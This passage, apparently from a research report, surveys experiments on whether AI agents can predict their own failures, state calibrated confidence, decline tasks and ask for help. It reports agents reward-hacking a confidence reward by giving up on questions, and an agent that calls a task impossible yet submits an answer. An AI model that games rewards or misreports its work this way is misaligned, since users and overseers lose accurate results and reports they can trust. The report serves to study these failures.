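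| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

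On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The gain in ranking was more modest. Its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by always stating 62% confidence. The separate classifier, a second model trained to judge the first one's answers, did nearly as well on HotpotQA. RLCR's advantage was larger on the unfamiliar questions, though its ECE there was still high, at 0.21.

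The results on mathematics were less favourable. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. A short round of training on examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%.

The reward contributed more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they had the RLCR model skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09. The benefit of reasoning discussed in the previous section therefore doesn't explain most of this result. Even after RLCR training, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers, sampled separately, often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar questions.

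*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised training produces calibrated confidence and that reinforcement learning then makes the model overconfident. It therefore proposes adding another round of supervised training, on the model's own outputs, after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Search tools and code tools

Using tools to answer a question adds a source of error, since the agent must also judge what the tools return. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared "evidence tools", such as web search, with "verification tools", such as a code interpreter. They ran Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a tool it was prompted to use, and with a tool it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

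| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 mathematics | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback from each tool. A failed program produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and an agent can mistake a page for evidence because it shares words with the question.

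This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved mathematics problems, so the subject changed along with the tool. The model also started out more confident in its wrong mathematics answers, so its confidence could drop further. The lowest confidence in the table is still 86%, for answers that were all wrong.

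The researchers then trained three search agents, built on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, to state a confidence with each answer. The agents searched a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018 and trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. One reward was RLCR's. Under it, a correct answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Xuan and colleagues' own reward separates the two:

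- a correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²), which is at least 1;
- a wrong answer earns −β₂c², which is at most 0.

The table shows accuracy, ECE and AUROC on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that the agents hadn't trained on.

| Model | Correctness reward | RLCR reward | Margin reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% / 0.61 / 0.70 | 21% / 0.03 / 0.98 | 37% / 0.19 / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% / 0.44 / 0.78 | 24% / 0.05 / 0.94 | 41% / 0.15 / 0.84 |
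| Qwen3-4B | 42% / 0.29 / 0.87 | 33% / 0.04 / 0.97 | 42% / 0.11 / 0.93 |

The RLCR agents' confidence estimates score by far the best, but their accuracy is the worst. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. An agent that gives up on a question and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that question, and its failure is easy to rank below successes, so giving up improves both ECE and AUROC. Both measures should therefore be reported with accuracy.

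In theory, RLCR's reward shouldn't cause this, because the average reward for trying with accurate confidence, p², is always above 0. One likely reason is that agents start out overconfident. An agent with a 20% chance of success and a stated confidence of 90% scores −0.45 on average if it tries and 0 if it gives up, so it may learn to give up before it learns to state its confidence accurately. With the confidence term at one third of its weight, the same attempt scores about −0.02, and agents trained with that weight kept their accuracy. But the full-weight reward hardly reduced accuracy in the experiments by Damani and colleagues or Tan and colleagues, so the problem may be specific to harder tasks or to agents that search.

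The third reward's advantage probably doesn't come from the margin. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the margin reward is a multiple of the weighted Brier reward (β = ½ corresponds to a weight of ⅓), so lowering the weight on the confidence term achieves the same separation. If they are unequal, the reward is not proper. For example, when β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 33% confidence.

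The trained agents' estimates transferred unusually well to SimpleQA-verified. The margin-trained agents had Brier scores of 0.11 to 0.19 on it, better than the 0.23 to 0.24 they would have got by always stating their own success rate. On the two sets used for training, all three margin-trained models did worse than that constant forecast. SimpleQA-verified asks about obscure facts, and an agent can perhaps tell more easily that an old copy of Wikipedia doesn't contain one.

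With live web search in place of the stored copy, calibration improved over the correctness-trained agents while accuracy stayed about the same. AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.66 to 0.82 for Qwen2.5-3B but fell from 0.83 to 0.77 for Qwen3-4B.

The researchers also applied the margin reward to a mathematics agent with a code interpreter. Its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024 problems, where its AUROC was 0.55. Because this was a new training run, it shows that the method works in a second domain but doesn't show that self-knowledge learned in search transfers to mathematics.

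### Scoring each step against the final outcome

The agents trained by Xuan and colleagues state their confidence in an answer they have already reached. But a user deciding whether to let an agent continue needs an estimate of how the whole attempt will end. In October 2026, Hathidara published a method that directly trains agents to make this estimate.

At every step, the agent writes one action and then, on the next line, the chance from 0 to 100 that the attempt will eventually succeed. It makes this estimate before it sees the result of the action. Training compares each estimate with the outcome of the whole attempt, not with whether that step was a good one.

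The labels come from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Hathidara ran six attempts at each task. If two succeed, every step of those two has the label 1 and every step of the other four has the label 0. The training signal for a step is

(Y − average Y in the group) + (r − average r in the group)

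where r is the reward for the confidence stated at that step. Suppose two steps from failed attempts have confidences of 20% and 80%. They earn Brier rewards of 0.96 and 0.36. If the group's average is 0.75, their signals are about −0.12 and −0.72. Training discourages both steps because the attempts failed, but it discourages the overconfident one much more. The two parts together amount to RLCR's reward applied at every step, so the agent still gains by succeeding.

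The full confidence reward has two further terms. The agent gets 0.2 for writing its confidence c in the required format. In two of the four versions, it also gets a "spread" term of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50% and keeps estimates from collapsing to 0 or 100%. This term makes the reward slightly improper. With the plain Brier reward, an agent whose chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is about 18% when p is 5%. The other two versions replace the spread term with a bonus for estimates far from the group's average. Two versions also reweight the Brier reward so that successes and failures count equally within a group.

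### Training on recorded attempts

Hathidara first tested the idea on recorded attempts by Qwen2.5-7B in three text environments: ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks mentioned earlier; TextWorld, a set of text adventure games; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model saw the history up to some step and wrote an action and a confidence, but the action was never carried out. The model earned rewards for matching the recorded action, using the right format and predicting the recorded outcome.

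| Environment | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | AUROC from step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In each environment, the 10% of steps with the highest trained confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But a predictor based only on how long the attempt had lasted and how much the model wrote did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara statistically controlled for those two variables, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it contained information beyond them.

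The improvement also looks larger than it was because the untrained model often omitted its confidence, and Hathidara counted each omission as 50%. On steps where the untrained model stated a number, its AUROC was 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld. The WebShop result is based on about 20 successful steps.

On WebShop, the form of the confidence reward made little difference to how well agents' confidence scores ranked successes above failures. Six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for a reward with no confidence term. The improper absolute-difference reward described above was one of the six and gave 0.84. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a reward encourages agents to report their true confidence.

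### Training the live agent

In the online runs, the agent trained on its own attempts as it made them, using 45 ALFWorld tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed before training. Each run had 120 rounds of 24 attempts, and each attempt could last up to 30 steps. The test used 128 other tasks. A control run rewarded only task success and the correct format. "Early" in the table means the first three steps.

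| Training | Task success | Early AUROC | ECE, all steps | Brier score, all steps | Success among the 10% most confident early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.250 | 49% |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.253 | 47% |
| Brier + spread | 19.4% | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.052 | 56% |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 19.7% | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 61% |
| Brier + distance from average | 18.9% | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 64% |
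| Balanced Brier + distance from average | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 66% |

All four confidence rewards lowered ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 and raised early AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Task success hardly changed, so the agents evidently didn't learn to fail on purpose, although the reward resembled the one that led Xuan and colleagues' search agents to give up.

As Hathidara points out, much of the fall in ECE over all steps came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. About 20% of the untrained agent's attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last much longer. Its average confidence was 48%, which training lowered to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about what the trained agents achieved, so most of the improvement in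 Brier score has the same explanation.

The early steps provide better evidence that the agent learned more than the base rate, since one in five of them belonged to a successful attempt. On these steps, an agent that always stated the base rate would have a Brier score of about 0.16, and the trained agents scored 0.14 to 0.16. Learning the base rate also can't explain the rise in early AUROC, because it doesn't change the order of the estimates.

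### Recognising hard tasks and failing attempts

The same-task comparisons described at the start of the report suggest that the gain in AUROC came mainly from better distinguishing easier tasks from harder ones. When Hathidara replaced each early estimate with the average for its task, the untrained agent scored 0.83 and the trained agents scored 0.85 to 0.90, though only one of the four gains was statistically significant. His main test, chosen before the experiment, compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The untrained agent scored 0.61 on it and the trained agents scored 0.59 to 0.66, with no significant improvement.

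That test had little power, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both a success and a failure before and after training. One version (Brier + distance from average) did beat the format-only control by 0.13 on the same comparison, but over just five tasks. The data don't rule out some foresight about individual attempts.

The clearest change was at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. The untrained agent's predictions there barely separated successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.56. In a separate check in which it always chose its most probable words, it stated exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. After training, first-step AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70. When comparing attempts at the same task, AUROC stayed at chance, so the agent was recognising tasks it would fail.

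Recognising them earlier is useful mainly to someone who has to decide immediately, because the untrained agent already ranked tasks well by the third step. If a user kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, 36% of attempts would succeed with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones.

The result was different in TextWorld, where Hathidara repeated the live training with the Brier and spread rewards. Task success rose from 15% to 26%. On tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training, the same-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. Every attempt at a task begins with the same description, so if the first-step gain is real, it would mean that the agent could judge the action it had just chosen.

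This is weak evidence that the agent can predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. Across all tasks with both successes and failures, the trained agent's early same-task AUROC was 0.51, close to guessing, and the format-only control's was 0.52. Hathidara also couldn't separate the effect of the confidence reward from the effect of stating a confidence more often. A live WebShop run was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts.

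Training a larger agent, Qwen2.5-14B, on ALFWorld with the same reward raised its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73, but the confidence interval for the gain (−0.02 to 0.07) includes zero. Each live result, for either model size, comes from a single training run, so a different random seed could change the order of the four versions.

### Prospects for frontier agents

A large developer probably has enough computing power to use this method. All of Hathidara's training, including failed runs, took about 200 GPU-hours. A developer that already trains agents with grouped attempts also has the outcomes it needs, and having the agent state its confidence adds only a few tokens to each step.

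It is less clear whether the skill would carry over to new tasks. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment and didn't test any agent outside its own. An agent that has learned that 6% of its steps lead to success would be badly calibrated on tasks it usually solves. Training on a wide mixture of tasks might help, because the agent would have to recognise which kind it faces. RLCR's results on unfamiliar questions are encouraging, but they cover only single answers, and the remaining error was large.

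Stronger agents also produce fewer useful comparisons. If an agent succeeds in 95% of its attempts at a task, all six attempts in a group will succeed about 74% of the time. From such a group, the agent can learn that the task is easy, but not how to recognise the rare attempt that will fail. A developer would have to find tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, as Hathidara did by choosing tasks with mixed outcomes. Many tasks that users assign also have no automatic test of success.

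A single outcome is also a noisy label. If an agent states 90% for a poor plan that happens to work, the reward reinforces whatever reasoning led to the 90%. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of models that forecast world events, Xu et al. (2026) warn that rewarding single outcomes can encourage this kind of rationalisation. They also describe a 14-billion-parameter model, trained with proper scores, that reportedly matched larger frontier models in accuracy and was better calibrated. This suggests that good rewards can partly make up for a model's smaller size, though forecasting world events is different from forecasting whether one's own work will succeed.

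The closest study on realistic software tasks trains agents to give a pass-or-fail verdict on their own work rather than a probability of success. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents of up to 30 billion parameters write a patch and a test for it. The agent lost 0.5 points if its test accepted an incorrect patch and 0.25 if it rejected a correct one. It earned points for tests that caught deliberately broken versions of the patch. A correct patch earned 3 points, more than the maximum from all the other reward terms combined, so the agent couldn't increase its reward by failing on purpose.

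On a fixed set of patches, the trained agent's tests rejected 87% of the wrong ones, up from 73% before this stage of training, and accepted more of the correct ones. The agent also solved 43% of problems, up from 35%. Still, only 42% of the patches its tests accepted were correct. Some of the gain probably comes from better tests, which give the agent new evidence about its patch, whereas Hathidara's method can only make better use of evidence the agent already has.

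No developer of a frontier agent appears to have reported training it to predict whether its own attempts will succeed. The closest published work from large companies used smaller models. It includes Anthropic's 2022 work training models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, as well as research by Hathidara, of SAP, and a study by Mohsin and colleagues from Stanford and AWS AI Labs. AWS researchers also contributed to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues), which studies calibration-aware reinforcement learning for decisions.

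Developers rarely publish the rewards they use, so some may already train confidence in this way. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated but not generally better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on GAIA. Training that mostly teaches an agent its average success rate would produce this pattern, but so would other changes, such as a higher success rate with no change in stated confidence.

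## Experiments on declining tasks and asking for help

An agent that can predict its failures is more useful only if it acts on the prediction, for example by declining the task or getting help. Researchers have tested whether models do this by offering them paid work they could decline, inserting expressions of doubt into their reasoning, and withholding information they need.

Whether an agent should ask for help depends on how much an answer would raise its chance of success. If the user forgot to specify a file format, the answer to one question might raise that chance from 5% to 90%. If the task is too hard for the agent, no answer will help, and the agent should decline the task or hand it over.

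### Declining paid work

The contract experiment that Barkan and colleagues published in December 2025 also tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received 512 sequences of the $1 coding contracts described earlier, with nine contracts in each. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Its earlier offers, decisions, code, results and total profit stayed in the prompt. A model that declined a contract never found out whether it would have succeeded, so it could detect overconfidence more easily than excessive caution.

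To make half of the contracts solvable, the researchers used 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after these sets were built, so they received slightly adjusted ones. The researchers left out the 676 problems that some models solved and others failed, so a model could choose well by recognising which problems are hard for all models, without knowing anything specific to itself.

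By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the contracts, the same share as a model with perfect foresight. Its profit rose, although its average stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate and made about zero profit. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After eight contracts, all the models still expected to succeed more than half of the time.

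The models had strong evidence that they were overconfident. A model with a true 90% chance of success on each of eight contracts would fail four or more in only about one of every 200 sequences, yet a model that accepted every contract failed four on average. The prompt also instructed the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Neither the evidence nor the instruction had much effect on GPT-4.1.

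Most of the extra profit came from caution, since discrimination improved only slightly. Under the profit formula, a model that accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.04 per offer. If it becomes more cautious and accepts only 70% and 30% of them, respectively, it earns $0.20, even though it ranks the contracts the same way. A model that accepted half of the contracts at random would earn nothing, so caution is profitable only if the model can rank contracts better than chance.

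### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their stated estimates, and made poor decisions because those estimates were too high. To test this, the researchers grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far and found the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. These cut-offs correctly classified nearly all the decisions.

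The cut-offs were higher than the 50% that would maximise average profit, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. A model indifferent between accepting and declining at an estimated success probability of p gives a one-dollar gain (1 − p)/p times the weight of a one-dollar loss, or a quarter of the weight at a cut-off of 80%. Every model was risk-averse in this sense, though most were less so when they were more than two dollars down.

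The evidence for rationality is weaker than it appears. If a model accepts nearly every contract, its decisions will fit a low cut-off whatever its reasons. The required format also put each decision directly after the estimate, which encourages the model to make them agree. The researchers checked that each model's implied value of money rose with its profit, but this check could not fail because the formula gives an extra dollar a positive value at any cut-off between 0% and 100%.

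The choices also don't show that the models were risk-averse, because a model that writes 80% but acts as if its chance were 50% makes the same decisions as a risk-averse model that acts on the 80%. Sonnet 3.5 may have learned to discount its estimates when making decisions without lowering its stated estimates much. In that case, its decisions reflected its record of failures better than its stated confidence did.

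Strong models can make good decisions when they can work out the probabilities from the evidence. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models had to decide whether to delegate jobs to an unreliable partner or pay for a backup. In one case, the partner had a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the final job, so delegating had an expected cost of 3.18, compared with 3.5 for the backup. The partner had also failed at an unrelated job, which should not have changed the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at 962 of 972 decision points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 787. The results support the view that strong models are limited more by poor estimates of their own chances of success than by poor reasoning from those estimates, although this experiment used a partner's chances and different models from those offered contracts.

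Barkan and colleagues infer that poor self-knowledge limits an agent wherever failure has serious consequences, even if the agent is pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They warn that this limit could weaken quickly as models improve.

### Better ranking without better decisions

An accurate ranking of attempts can also fail to improve decisions. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent a "controller", a cheap model that could instruct it to check its work, change its approach or give up. The main controller was Jev 1.13, a model built to choose from a fixed list of options and assign a probability to each. The agent attempted each of 21 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks three times with each controller. One alternative controller chose at random, with probabilities matching how often Jev chose each option on other tasks.

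The table includes each controller's AUROC for finished attempts.

| Controller | Attempts passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to check per attempt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | – | – |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 | – |

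Jev was best at ranking the attempts but was badly underconfident. When the agent tried to finish, Jev gave an average probability of 50% that the work was complete, but 87% of these attempts passed. Vats replayed 53 such moments from the runs without a controller, and Jev would have asked for a check in 29 of them. The work was already correct in 23 of those 29 (79%), so recalibration would probably have prevented most of these requests.

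Jev raised the cost of a typical task by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 36%. The evidence that it brought no benefit is weaker, because the interval for the change in pass rate runs from −11 to +13 percentage points. The extra cost averaged about $0.03 per attempt, so if a solved task were worth $3, one additional success in 100 attempts would cover it. A study of this size couldn't detect such a small gain. The random controller was cheaper than Jev, but it also intervened less often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of Jev's choices.

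No controller told the agent to give up, although stopping hopeless attempts was the most direct way to save money. All 15 attempts at one task failed, and each continued until it reached a time or spending limit.

### Choosing between an answer and a tool

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (September 2026) tested how a reasoning model responds to confidence expressed in its own chain of thought, rather than to outside advice like the controller's. They used nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM-Z1 families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

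Each model first answered up to 1,000 questions from each of two sets without a tool, to show which questions it could solve alone. It then saw the same questions with a search or retrieval tool available. The researchers let it reason, stopped it just before it finished reasoning, and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then keep reasoning before it answered or called the tool. Since everything before the inserted sentence was identical, any difference in the model's choice came from that sentence.

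One question was whether Gandhi had watched the television show *Bonanza*. A Qwen3 model correctly reasoned that Gandhi died in 1948 and the show began in 1959. After the researchers inserted the sentence expressing doubt, the model searched the web to confirm the dates.

The doubtful sentence led models to use the tool more often than the confident one did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points across the 18 combinations of model and question set. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

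The changes in behaviour were mostly unrelated to whether the model needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong alone, or to its own answer on one it had got right. A median of 42% of changes were well targeted, only about 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been spread across questions at random. Gemma4-E4B used the retrieval tool on 13% of questions after the confident sentence and 80% after the doubtful one, but only 29% of its changes were well targeted.

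The researchers inserted both sentences on every question, whether or not the model could answer it, so a model that always followed them would target its tool calls no better than random selection. To do better, the model had to ignore the sentence when it was wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that models would waste an accurate signal. If a probe or another reliable estimator supplied the doubt, following it would help, because the model would call the tool when the estimator predicted failure. The study didn't test this.

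The models' choices without any inserted sentence are better evidence of whether they act on what they know about themselves. They used the tool more often on questions they had failed alone than on questions they had solved, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. If we treat tool use as a forecast of failure, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. The difference ranged from −2.5 to +26.6 points, so some models did considerably better on some questions.

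The true link between ability and tool use may be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because the measure of ability was noisy. A single attempt decided whether a model "could" answer a question, and offering the tool changed some answers even when the model didn't use it. Among questions that models answered without the tool in both runs, 9% of initially correct answers became wrong and 14% of initially wrong answers became correct.

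Saxena and Upadhyay also replaced the tool with an expert that, according to the prompt, was free and always right. Given that description, asking had no downside, yet the models still answered 19% to 96% of questions alone. Without help, they had failed 11% to 45% of the questions they chose to answer alone. Gemma4-31B, the most accurate of the nine models, answered 96% of the questions in one set alone and had failed 15% of those, so the expert could have corrected its answers to about 14% of the set.

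Models were most reluctant to ask on questions whose source passages were already in the prompt, perhaps because an expert seemed unnecessary. They may also not have believed the description of the expert. They were generally no more willing to ask the free expert than to use the ordinary tool, but their choices were slightly better with the expert. On matched questions, the median gap between failed and solved questions rose from 5.4 to 10.2 points.

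### Asking for information that only a person has

The expert could help because a model might answer a question incorrectly, but even a model that could otherwise do a task has to ask when the instruction leaves out a necessary fact. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks, which showed that incomplete instructions make agents perform worse and that letting them ask questions recovers part of the loss.

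In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (April 2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether agents notice missing, ambiguous or contradictory information while they work. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database questions that strong models could usually solve, and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. An agent might have to count a racing team's "quick pit stops" without knowing what qualifies as quick, list countries "in the Middle East" when the boundary depends on the user, or report on northern California schools when the request names southern ones.

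Most of these gaps aren't apparent from the instructions alone. For example, an agent has to open the database to discover that several columns could contain a school's "overall rating". In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it couldn't.

Agents had a tool for asking a simulated person questions. According to the benchmark's web page, Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions told agents that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't settle themselves. A language model compared each question with a list of the missing information. If the question targeted an item on the list, the model supplied that item. Otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant.

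The benchmark scores the questions with Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

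| Model | Tasks | Passed, all information given | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
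| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The models had the skill to do most of the tasks, so most of the loss came from failing to get the missing information. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models noticed fewer gaps in software tasks because they could fill them with common programming practices, which were plausible but wrong for the task.

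The drop is also larger than the recall figures alone would suggest, because an agent must fill every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks.

Newer models have improved on some of these results. Trinh and colleagues later added GPT-5.5, which passed 32% of the software tasks when it had to ask for help, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Its recall on those tasks was 55%, twice that of GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15%, up from 9% for Opus 4.6, but its recall did not improve.

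### Three ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures and found a different pattern in each family of models. The two original GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without detecting that anything was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to find countries with stable economic conditions, although according to the database's notes the column did not exist. Letting the models ask a person made little difference to this pattern, because they seldom identified a reason to ask.

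Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem but failed to resolve it. It sometimes wrote that a task was impossible as specified and then submitted an answer. This behaviour accounted for 45% of one class of failures in runs where Claude had no one to ask and 40% in runs where it could ask, but each percentage is based on only 20 failures. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that an agent can recognise uncertainty without acting on it.

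Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but they were broad, and only 36% targeted a gap. It asked an average of 2.7 questions per software task and missed most of the gaps.

These patterns are better read as descriptions of particular models on particular tasks than as stable properties of each model family, which is how the researchers treat them. Gemini's behaviour changed considerably between the two kinds of task, and GPT-5.5 asked about twice as many of the gaps as GPT-5.4 with the same precision. The patterns also call for different remedies. A more accurate estimate of success might alert a model to wrong beliefs it would otherwise miss, but a model that already detects that it is stuck needs to learn to ask for help.

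### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated. It also received a final reward equal to the share of the task's gaps it had asked about.

Under this reward, a successful question on a task with four gaps earns 0.3 immediately and adds 0.25 to the final reward, while a wasted one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a gap. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for wasted questions.

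The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. Precision, recall and the share of tasks passed all improved, although the reward didn't depend on solving the task. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks asked better questions on database tasks, with smaller gains. With 30 test tasks, each additional task passed raises the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

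Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it couldn't resolve alone. A simpler explanation is that it learned to expect missing information and to ask specific questions about it. Every training task had at least three gaps, so the model never practised on a complete request, which needs no questions. Under both explanations, the skill would transfer between software and databases. Giving the trained model the original, complete tasks and counting its questions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

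### The price of a needless question

An agent can ask about every missing detail and still be impractical because it asks too many irrelevant questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions per software task, and the simulated person rejected about 3.5 of them as irrelevant. It passed only 9% of these tasks, so it had more than 35 questions rejected for each task it passed. On the database tasks, it asked almost as many questions but had only about two rejected per task, and it passed four times as many tasks.

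These counts probably exaggerate the burden on a real user. The simulated user rejected questions as too broad and supplied at most one missing detail per question, while a real user could answer a broad question with several useful details. In a check against human labels, it also rejected about 9% of valid questions.

Ask-F1 doesn't measure whether the questions are worth the interruption, because it gives precision and recall the same weight for every user. Suppose a task has five gaps. One agent asks 25 questions, fills all five gaps and scores 33%. Another asks two good questions, misses three gaps and scores 57%. Only the first can complete the task. If a finished task is worth $50 and each question takes $1 of someone's time, the first agent earns $25 if it succeeds, while the second loses $2. If each question takes $5 of a specialist's time, the first agent loses $75 even if it succeeds,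 and the second loses $10.

Pass rates can't settle this either, because they don't measure the questions an agent asks. Scale AI points out that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed about 20% of tasks overall, although Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%. Gemini obtained more of the missing information but often not all of it, so a user would have answered useful questions and still received a wrong result.

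## What deployed agents do and report

Companies that sell agents rarely ask them to estimate their probability of success. Users have to judge how far to trust the work by when the agent asks questions, when it stops and what it writes at the end. Researchers have counted the questions that a coding agent asks in real use and compared agents' final reports with what the agents did.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

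Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers sampled 500,000 interactive sessions and had Claude classify the complexity of the user's goal so they could relate questions to task difficulty. Privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

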